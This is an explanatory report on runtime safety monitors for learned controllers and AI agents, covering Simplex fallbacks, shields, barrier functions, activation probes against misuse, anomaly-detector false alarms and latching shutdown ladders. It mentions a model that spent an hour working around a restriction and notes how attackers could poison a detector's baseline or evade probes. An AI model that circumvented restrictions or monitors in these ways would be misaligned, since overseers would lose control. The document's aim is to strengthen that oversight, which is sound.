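In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex architecture for two machines controlled by neural networks. On both machines, the network ran in one isolated part of the computer, and the monitor and fallback controller ran in another.

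The first machine balances a pole on the end of a motor-driven arm. Four numbers describe its state x: two angles and the speeds at which they change. The fallback is a textbook controller that pushes back in proportion to the error. The researchers approximated its recoverable region by an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1

where they chose the matrix P to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The left-hand side works as a danger gauge that reads 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor reads it every 2 milliseconds and also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. When somebody gave the pole a strong push, the network drove it towards falling, the monitor switched, and the fallback steadied it.

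However, this monitor tested the present state, not the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee requires the prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was well inside the true region. No failure occurred in their experiments. Leaving out the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a safety case for a vehicle would need it.

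The second machine is a small rover that drives a 20-metre course of corridors. Its monitor uses three zones around the rover instead of a computed region. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover still finished the course, with the monitor repeatedly limiting its speed.

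The attack result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a two-metre-wide corridor. They justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 m/s, but the attack removed that limit. They also describe individual runs without failure rates, so the rover experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it would fail.

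### When the machine doesn't match its equations

The 39.3-metre figure assumes a dry road. If a wet road halves the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 72.7 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed 6 m/s² could apply its rule correctly and hand over with 39.3 metres left, but the car would hit the lorry at 14 m/s.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, measured the effect of such a mismatch on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Its monitor makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. The researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way and recorded how far the robot strayed before the fallback recovered it. They first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the recoverable region. Predicting one step ahead was enough, and in 4,000 runs the robot never strayed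 more than 0.98 metres. The real robot behaved very differently:

| Steps predicted | Time ahead | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Predicting more steps ahead compensated for these effects by making the monitor switch earlier. But the researchers chose 15 steps by experiment, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from testing, not from the proof. In a more realistic test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an urban track three times. With 12 steps of prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

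### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learned controller for a while. Two related methods leave it in charge and correct single actions.

*Shields* come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that can be placed before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

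A toy car on a row of squares shows what the shield computes. Each turn, the car raises its speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and then moves that many squares. At speed 3, it needs three free squares to stop, because it moves two, then one, then none. At that speed, the shield permits only braking if there are three to five free squares ahead. With six to nine, it also permits keeping the speed, and with ten or more, it also permits acceleration. With fewer than three free squares, no action is safe, so the shield must never let the car reach that state.

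If something other than the agent can also move, the calculation becomes a game between the agent and its surroundings. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a state as safe only if the agent has a strategy that works whatever the surroundings do. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates models of small grid worlds, including one where an adversary chases the agent, and does this calculation once for each, before training. Outside such worlds, somebody has to supply a model, and a full one can be too large. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states, so designers use a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety. If the simplified model leaves out a move that the surroundings can make, the shield may permit a fatal action.

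*Control barrier functions* suit machines that move continuously. Engineers define a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and require at every moment that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. Even if the margin always shrinks as fast as the rule allows, it follows h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

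For the car, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance, and let α be 0.5 per second. At 20 m/s, the rule forbids the car to accelerate once the gap falls to 79 metres. At 60 metres it requires braking of at least 2.7 m/s², and at 39.3 metres, where h is zero, at least 5.5 m/s². The Simplex monitor would have let the car continue at full speed until about 41 metres and then braked at 6 m/s². The barrier function intervenes earlier but more gently, and a larger α would make it intervene later. When a proposed action breaks the rule, a program picks the closest permitted action.

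| Method | What it does to an unsafe action | What it assumes about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Puts the fallback in charge | The fallback's effect on the machine is known, and so is how far the state can move before the next decision |
| Shield | Removes or replaces that action | A finite model includes every relevant move of the surroundings, or their probabilities |
| Control barrier function | Changes it as little as possible | Equations of motion and the limits of the controls are known |

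Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small onboard computers. They point out that barrier functions are hard to construct for complicated machines whose controls have limits, and that the program may find no action that satisfies every constraint. Near the boundary, the correction can also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out motors. Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger grows. But if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the commands can cancel out and send the machine straight into it.

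### Checking a neural certificate in flight

Deriving the braking margin takes a few lines of algebra. For more complicated machines, engineers can train a neural network, called a *neural certificate*, to compute h, often training it alongside the controller. The certificate proves safety only if it meets the barrier conditions everywhere, which training doesn't guarantee.

Verifying a certificate in advance becomes slow as the network grows. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) tested an existing verification tool on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. The tool took 50 seconds to check a certificate with two layers of eight neurons, and after two hours it had not finished checking one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

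Their alternative is to check the certificate during operation, and only in the region that the satellite could reach soon. If the monitor observes the satellite every ε seconds and the fallback needs T seconds to act, each check must look ahead

2ε + T

seconds. One ε covers the time the check itself may take, and the other covers the wait for the next result. With ε at 0.1 seconds and T at 5, the monitor must look 5.2 seconds ahead. It doesn't need to know how the controller works, only the satellite's equations of motion and the limits of its thrusters.

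The researchers ran 323 simulated approaches from random starting points. For a 16-layer certificate known to be faulty, the monitor gave a warning in 5 approaches when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Not all of these approaches were heading for an accident. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the region the satellite might reach, and that region grows with the lookahead. A longer lookahead therefore gives the fallback more time but also triggers it more often when it isn't needed.

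The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't establish. Henzinger and colleagues say that checks may slow down near the boundary of the certified region, where a late answer would do the most harm.

### An obstacle that the monitor can't detect

All these calculations require the lorry's position. If the monitor gets its information from the same camera network that missed the lorry, it will miss the lorry too and will not trigger braking. The rover avoids part of this problem because its monitor and fallback use only lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

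An earlier design called Perception Simplex applies the idea to cars. Beside the learned system, it runs a simple lidar program that is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If that distance is 30 metres for the smallest obstacle that matters, the braking formula gives a top speed of about 17 m/s, before any allowance for the time between checks.

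The lidar program detects obstacles but not lanes, so the car also brakes for harmless objects beside its lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets this safety program use the learned system's lane markings. Safety standards normally forbid such use of unverified information. *Synergistic Simplex* permits it only if the function supplying the information is independent of the function being protected, meaning that neither uses the other's output. The safety program may not use information from a function that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one error there could make both the detector and its check fail.

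They tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and a fault that made the learned system miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car crashed every time and both protected designs always stopped. When it was in the next lane, no car crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in one run out of ten. The new design finished in seven, because it usually eased off the accelerator instead of braking. In a separate simulator, the safety program also reported the missed obstacle to the learned planner so that it could plan a way round, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

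Despite this gain, the new design protects less well than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle alone does so with probability 0.9, and a lane error misleads the safety program with probability 0.5. If both errors occur, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give an accident probability of 0.2 with Perception Simplex, 0.56 with the new design and 0.92 with no protection. They exclude double failures from the guarantees of both designs, which is consistent, but their definition of independence doesn't make such failures rare. In their test system, one learned model produces both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so low sun or heavy rain could spoil both at once. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move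 away, so it doesn't cover a child running into the road.

### What switching costs, and when to switch back

A cautious monitor also switches unnecessarily, and the machine then performs no better than its fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues measured this in simulation for an earlier delivery robot with the same 1-metre limit (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025). They ran each controller 30 times on a gently curved track and on a track with square corners.

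| Controller | Curved track: average speed | Curved track: largest deviation | Square track: average speed | Square track: largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.544 m/s | 0.227 m | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Fallback alone | 0.498 m/s | 0.202 m | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Simplex with both | 0.543 m/s | 0.192 m | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |

On the curved track, Simplex kept nearly all the learned controller's speed. On the square track, it prevented the violation but was hardly faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path, so an engineer could have left the learned controller out for that track.

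Part of the loss came from the rule for switching back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the state is recoverable, the learned controller may immediately push the robot out of the recoverable region again. The two controllers can then alternate rapidly, which may make the system unstable even if each is stable by itself. To prevent this, the researchers made the fallback keep control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in the simulations they had used to map its recoverable region. At about 0.5 m/s, the robot covers some 6 metres in that time, which is most of a straight section between corners.

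A method with fewer drawbacks is to use different thresholds for leaving the learned controller and returning to it. The pendulum's monitor switches to the fallback when the gauge reaches 1 and returns control only when the gauge falls below 0.1. The 2026 version of the delivery robot also has no fixed waiting time, and returns control once the robot is in a small region around its path.

Neither method removes the cause of the switch. If a sensor is still blocked, the learned controller will make the same mistake again, and control will keep passing back and forth, only more slowly. In that case it is safer to require a person's approval, as the rover does after a full stop. A designer could return control automatically after the first handover and require approval after, say, the third in an hour.

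### Tasks with no verified fallback

A short program can stop a car because a few measurable quantities define what "safe" means for it. Many tasks of language-model agents have no such definition, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* acknowledges that for many open-ended tasks the safety requirement is difficult even to specify. Nobody can write a small verified program that finishes negotiating a lease or reorganising a company's accounts. Stopping the agent isn't always safe either. If it stops halfway through moving customer records, some may exist in two places and others in neither.

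For some of these tasks the fallback can be a program that undoes the agent's work, such as one that restores a database from a backup. The recoverable region is then everything the program can still reverse, and as with the car, there is a last moment to switch. If a bank lets customers cancel a transfer within 30 minutes and cancelling takes five, the monitor has at most 25 minutes to detect a bad one. Tether, which runs an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the files, uses the same idea when it discards forbidden changes. An email can't be recalled once the recipient has read it, so any check on its content has to come before the agent sends it.

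## Detecting anomalies that no rule describes

A dose can be within every limit in the doctor's order and still be wrong for the patient. An anomaly detector is meant to catch some of these cases.

To build an anomaly detector, engineers choose what to observe, learn what is normal, compute a score, set a threshold, and decide what happens when a score exceeds it. For the pump, they could observe the patient's measurements, the learned model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), the proposed rates, or the sequence of proposals over a night.

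Suppose they observe blood pressure and infusion rate together. In the hospital's records, high rates usually go with low pressure, because that is when patients need the drug. Let u and v be the distances of the pressure and the rate from their averages, in standard deviations, and let their correlation ρ be −0.8. A common score is

D² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the pressure is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the rate 1.5 above, the score is 2.5. If both are 1.5 above average, the score is 22.5, although neither number is unusual by itself. When the measurements follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a fraction e^(−t/2) of normal minutes score above t, so a threshold of 13.8 flags 0.1% of them, or about 1.4 a day. The second case is above this threshold, so the system flags a high drug rate in a patient whose pressure is already high, even though nobody wrote a rule against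 it.

Computer security has used anomaly detection since the 1980s. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts it with signature detection, which searches for patterns of known attacks and tends to miss new ones. Most detectors now deployed on language models fall between the two, because they don't need a rule for each fault but do learn from previously collected, labelled examples of harm.

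### Unfamiliar inputs and familiar mistakes

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as data from a patient with a rare condition. A model is more likely to be wrong about such a patient, but it can also be wrong about an ordinary one.

Suppose 2% of 100,000 proposals concern unfamiliar patients, and the model gets 10% of those wrong but only 0.2% of the others. That makes 200 errors on unfamiliar patients and 196 on familiar ones. A detector that flagged every proposal about an unfamiliar patient would catch the 200 errors and miss the 196. It would also flag 1,800 correct proposals.

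A detector that scores only the proposed rates has the opposite weakness. Six millilitres an hour is an ordinary rate, so it gets a low score even when it is dangerous for the patient. If a partly blocked line makes the pressure look low, both detectors may raise no alarm, because the readings resemble those of a familiar kind of patient and the dose suits the readings.

### Why most alarms are false

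Suppose an AI service carries out a million actions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. Its detector catches 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day it raises 9.5 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its roughly 1,010 alarms are real. In general, if a fraction p of actions is dangerous, the detector catches a fraction c of those, and f is its false-alarm rate, then

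P(dangerous, given an alarm) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Because the proportion of dangerous actions, p, is so small, the false-alarm rate, f, affects the share of alarms that are real far more than the detection rate, c, does. Catching every dangerous action would raise that share only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

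Axelsson reached a similar figure for a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting about ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

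An alarm that is usually false can still justify a minor precaution. A 0.94% chance of harm is above the pump's 0.5% threshold for refusing a change, so the software should hold the present rate for a minute. That chance doesn't necessarily justify calling a nurse, because nurses would then have to answer 1,010 calls a day.

### What a second check does

A slower, more resource-intensive check can examine only the flagged actions. Suppose it confirms 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones as dangerous.

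| Arrangement | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share real | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| With the second check | 8.55 | 10 | 46% | 1.45 |
| With a second check that is wrong about 10% of flagged harmless actions | 8.55 | 100 | 7.9% | 1.45 |

Nearly half the alarms are now real, but the miss rate has almost tripled, from 5% to 14.5%, because this check, unlike a layer that can only block, can release an action that the detector had stopped. The last row may be closer to practice, since the harmless actions that the detector flags are the ones that look dangerous, and the second check may wrongly flag them too.

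BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes Anthropic's Auto Mode as a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a check that reasons at length about whatever the filter flags. Auto Mode is meant for cases in which the agent oversteps its instructions. Anthropic's examples from its own incident log include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code.

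gu-log (2026) relays the company's measurements. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second check cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of overstepping, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, and on 1,000 synthetic data thefts from 1.8% to 5.7%. The 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate is per call, so a user would see false alarms in a larger share of runs. In a run of 25 calls with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5%, close to the share of harmless runs that Auto Mode interrupted in the tests by Sistla and colleagues.

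### Adding up small deviations

A fault that develops slowly may never produce one striking reading. The cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations until they become significant. After each reading x, the software computes

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k is subtracted every time so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate, and the zero prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later fault.

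For the pump, let x be the amount by which the cuff reads higher than the pressure line, compared with their usual difference and measured in standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a steady x of 1.5 adds 1 to S with each reading, so S reaches 5 and the alarm sounds on the fifth. A single odd reading of 3 raises S only to 2.5, and S then falls by about 0.5 with each normal reading.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer and real ones later. If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the average number of readings before an alarm is approximately

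(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the average of x minus k, and b is h + 1.166. With k = 0.5 and a cuff reading every five minutes, this gives:

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a shift of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 hours | 23 minutes |
| 5 | 3.3 days | 28 minutes |
| 8 | 66 days | 43 minutes |

Twenty extra minutes of delay reduce false alarms more than fiftyfold, which is worthwhile if the patient can safely wait. A test that checked each reading separately against a limit of three standard deviations would give a false alarm every 2.6 days and take 75 minutes on average to detect the same shift. It is still useful for sudden large jumps, which it usually catches at once.

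The figures in the table are optimistic for a real patient. A cuff that reads high once will probably read high again five minutes later, and these runs of high readings make false alarms more frequent. The test also rarely detects a shift smaller than k, so designers usually set k to half the smallest shift that matters.

### Predicting trouble from past runs

The cumulative-sum test detects a departure that has already begun. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the current situation is likely to lead to a dangerous one.

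Engineers choose a few yes-or-no conditions. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from each state to each of the others and turns the counts into probabilities. In one model, the stove was off with the robot in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

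ProbGuard uses these numbers to compute the chance of never reaching the dangerous state, and it intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold θ. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is outside. At each step it has a 30% chance of returning, which ends the danger, a 10% chance of having been away too long, and a 60% chance that nothing changes. The chance of staying safe, P, satisfies P = 0.3 + 0.6P, so it is 75%. ProbGuard would therefore intervene if θ were 0.9 but not if it were 0.7.

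The driving tests used a simulator and seven scenarios in which the car broke a traffic law or crashed. ProbGuard warned before every violation. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios, with three under a second. The car in the braking example needs 3.6 seconds to stop from 20 metres a second, so a warning of less than a second would often be useless. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came with θ at 0.7, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe run at that setting, so the early warning is little evidence that it can tell dangerous runs from safe ones.

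In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, controlled the robot. ProbGuard could either stop the robot or add a warning to the model's instructions and let the model reconsider.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
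| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold left about one unsafe outcome for every four completed tasks. Warning the model instead left slightly more, about 1.2 for every four, but the robot finished over four times as many tasks. A warning is therefore a good option when the model only makes careless mistakes. It offers no protection if the model ignores it, so a dangerous machine still needs a layer that can block the action.

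ProbGuard only partly detects unforeseen dangers, because someone must first define the dangerous state. It also assumes that the future depends only on the present state. If the robot behaves differently when its battery is low and no condition includes battery level, the estimates will be wrong, and more data won't correct them. ProbGuard learned each model from 30 runs, but by its own calculation a statistical guarantee would require at least 185, and sometimes as many as 100,000.

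### Detectors that read a model's activations

Having a second language model read everything that the first one reads and writes takes a lot of computation. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that uses numbers the first model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate small model.

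One system protects Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe that reads the model's activations scores every exchange, and a separate classifier examines the suspicious ones. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so the classifier's score can't simply override the probe's. In tests on past attacks, the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Reading activations may therefore provide some of the independence that is hard to get by adding another language model.

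Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test of the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. The system added about 1% to the computation required, down from 23.7%. This reduction is the more important result, because a later version of the old system already refused only 0.073% of queries, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036% with eight times the added computation.

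*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes based on this work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for the same purpose that scores requests, reasoning and tool calls throughout an agent's work.

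| System | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | All but one serious break in about 198,000 attempts by testers | At most 0.05% of real queries | About 1% more computing |
| Kramár and colleagues | 91% of short attacks, 74% of attacks spread over several turns, 58% of attacks disguised as stories | 0.7% of short coding requests, 6.7% of legitimate security questions | Less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model check |
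| Alfano and colleagues | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.44% of harmless test conversations, 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | 0.6% less output with an extra processor, 4.8% less without |

These rates are not comparable with one another, because the attacks and the harmless cases differ. The base-rate problem also applies to them. If one coding session in 10,000 were malicious and the probe of Alfano and colleagues caught every one, fewer than 2% of the sessions it flagged would be malicious at a false-alarm rate of 0.56%.

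The 93.1% is probably also slightly too high. A language model labelled the test passages, and the researchers excluded any passage on which its answers conflicted, which presumably removed many of the hardest cases. When the researchers replayed attacks that had beaten the model's own safeguards, the probe cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attackers had never practised against the probe, and might have found more gaps if they had.

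#### One harmful sentence in a million words

A probe scores every token, and engineers must decide how to combine the scores. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short inputs and tested them on long ones. The harmless test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole input | 99.1% | 0.5% |
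| Highest score anywhere (five versions) | 0 to 1.7% | 1.9% to 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens (two versions) | 3.0% to 5.2% | 1.0% to 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens hides a short harmful request. Using the highest single score finds the request but lets any harmless token cause a false alarm. Averaging over a short window missed a few more attacks but raised fewer false alarms than any version that used the highest single score. Like the cumulative sum, it works because real harm usually affects several neighbouring tokens, while a random spike affects only one. The probes also differed in other ways, so the method of combining scores may not explain all of the difference in results.

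The same researchers also passed uncertain cases, those with probe scores in the middle of the range, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and let the probe decide the rest by itself. About 8% of inputs went to Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Checking uncertain cases can correct some of the probe's misses as well as its false alarms, whereas checking only alarms cannot correct misses.

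### When "normal" changes or somebody corrupts it

A hospital that starts to admit sicker patients will use higher doses, and a detector trained on last year's records will raise more and more false alarms. Continually updating the baseline can reduce these false alarms, but the baseline can also come to include the effects of a fault, so that the detector no longer flags them.

Suppose the pump's software keeps a baseline for the usual difference between the cuff and pressure line readings, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new difference. If a blockage widens the difference by 0.04 standard deviations per reading, the baseline trails by only 0.4 standard deviations. That is less than the allowance k of 0.5, so the cumulative sum adds up only noise. After 250 readings, or about 21 hours, the difference has grown by ten standard deviations, possibly without an alarm. The software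 should therefore also compare each reading with a fixed baseline that only an authorised person can change.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Axelsson mentions the possibility of training a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. The attacker doesn't need to supply much of the data. If engineers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training records exceed it, and the attacker supplies 0.5% of the training records, at least four-fifths of the attacker's records won't exceed it. Past mistakes can have the same effect, as with the hospital whose records made excessive doses look normal. Engineers can reduce the risk by training only on data from reviewed periods, and by checking after every update that the detector still flags a stored set of known faults.

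A threshold can also be wrong because the test data don't resemble real use. Alfano and colleagues set one threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations in their validation data. It flagged 2% of harmless security questions from another source, but only 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions. A company that chose the threshold from the coding sessions alone would badly underestimate how often it would interrupt security professionals.

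Tests can hide this problem if they vary only the attacks. In a large American evaluation of intrusion detectors, detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack while false-alarm rates stayed steady. Axelsson suspected that the false-alarm rates were steady only because the harmless background traffic was the same in training and testing. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) avoids part of the problem by testing each probe only on benchmarks that were not used to train it. It also advises against describing the target too specifically, since details taken from one benchmark made detection worse on others.

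Testing must also include enough harmless cases to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. One language model that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below one in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, all from the setting where the detector will run.

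## Stopping the system automatically

An alarm protects people only if something acts on it. Responses range from refusing one action to stopping every machine that runs the same model. A response that is too mild leaves the danger in place, but stopping more than necessary removes a service that people may need. Designers can therefore have the system use stronger responses as the evidence gets worse.

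### Four rungs

Suppose the hospital has 40 pumps that all run the same learned model, and each pump has three independent detectors. Its ladder could look like this:

| Rung | Trigger | Time limit | What the software preserves | Who may release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block one action | A proposal breaks a rule, a check fails, or any one detector raises an alarm | Lasts until the next proposal, a minute later | The proposal, the readings behind it and the reason for refusing | Nobody needs to |
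| 2. Withdraw permissions: the model may no longer raise the rate | Three refusals in ten minutes | Starts before the next proposal; moves to rung 3 after ten minutes if nobody responds | The last hour of proposals and readings | The patient's nurse |
| 3. Freeze the task: the pump ignores the model | Two of the three detectors raise an alarm together, or rung 2 runs out of time | Starts within a second; the pump holds its last good rate for at most five minutes, then uses the fallback controller | The model's inputs and working memory, and the version of every program | A doctor |
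| 4. Stop the whole system: all 40 pumps disconnect the model | The same fault at two pumps, or signs of tampering | Reaches every pump within a minute; has no automatic end | All of the above from every pump, on a computer that the model can't reach | A doctor and an engineer together |

The second rung exists because a model can keep trying. The monitor described earlier wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals, so a model that makes fifty independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. If the model loses the relevant permission after three refusals, the chance falls to 14%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for an hour to get around a restriction where earlier models had given up. Controls that judge one action at a time are poorly suited to stopping such persistence, because no single attempt has to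 look alarming.

On the third rung, OpenAI lets a monitor pause a long-running model's session, and the user then decides whether it continues. This is reasonable when the user would suffer any harm. A user who is waiting for a result is a worse judge of danger to somebody else, so a doctor decides for the pump. In other cases no user is present. According to The Rundown AI, the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra model can slow, pause or stop even legitimate tasks. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may then request a review, but a task that another program submitted stops.

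Freezing a program is better than ending it, because ending it usually erases its working memory, which investigators may need to find out what went wrong. The software should cut off the model's ability to act before copying that memory, since copying can take minutes. It should also cancel the model's passwords and access keys centrally, because deleting them from the model's own computer would not help if the model had already copied them elsewhere.

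The hospital can skip rungs if a trigger is serious. If it finds that someone has altered the model's files, it should go straight to the fourth rung. But that moves 40 patients to a simpler controller in the same minute, and the nurses on duty may not be able to watch them all. The hospital should know beforehand how many patients its staff can manage without the model.

### Stops that hold

When a worker hits the emergency-stop button on a factory machine, the button stays down. Somebody has to twist or pull the button to release it, and even then the machine doesn't move until somebody presses start. Engineers call this *latching*. A latched stop holds until a person deliberately releases it, even if the condition that caused it has gone away.

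Without a latch, the model can regain control every time an intermittent fault clears. Suppose the pressure line clogs whenever the patient lies on one side. The detectors raise an alarm at 03:00, the patient turns over at 03:02, and the model resumes with a normal reading. At 03:10 it happens again. Each episode ends before anyone arrives, and by morning the patient may have had several wrong doses. On the example ladder, the first rung doesn't latch but the other three do, so the software can move up to them by itself but only a person can bring it down from them.

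The logic is short:

```
every second:
    if danger is detected:
        locked = true
    else if a valid release order has arrived:
        locked = false
    save locked to permanent storage
    if locked:
        ignore the model
```

A release order has no effect while the danger persists, so nobody can switch the alarm off by pressing release repeatedly. The program saves the lock's state to permanent storage because a restart would otherwise clear it, and people often restart machines that aren't working. If the program can't read the saved value when it starts, it should assume the lock is on. The model must have no way to send a release order or restart the program with a fresh value.

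The drawback of latching is that each false alarm takes up somebody's time. A false refusal on the first rung makes the patient wait a minute, while a false freeze means a doctor has to come to the bedside.

### Permission that runs out

A stop order may never arrive, because the network may fail, the program that sends the order may crash, or somebody may cut the cable. Designers can avoid this problem by requiring the model to have continual permission to run. Some trains work this way and brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. In software, the controller issues permission that lasts a few seconds and keeps renewing it. If renewals stop arriving for any reason, the permission expires and the model stops.

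Suppose the controller sends a renewal every five seconds and the network has an independent 1% chance of losing each one. The model stops by mistake only if the network loses every renewal due before the expiry.

| Permission lasts | Renewals lost in a row before a false stop | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 2 | 14 hours |
| 17 seconds | 3 | 58 days |
| 22 seconds | 4 | 16 years |

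The first column is also roughly the longest time the model can keep running after the controller decides to stop it, since the controller may have just sent a renewal. Five more seconds of delay make false stops a hundred times rarer. Real networks would cause more false stops than this because they tend to lose messages in bursts. A 20-second outage would stop the model at either of the first two settings and possibly at the third.

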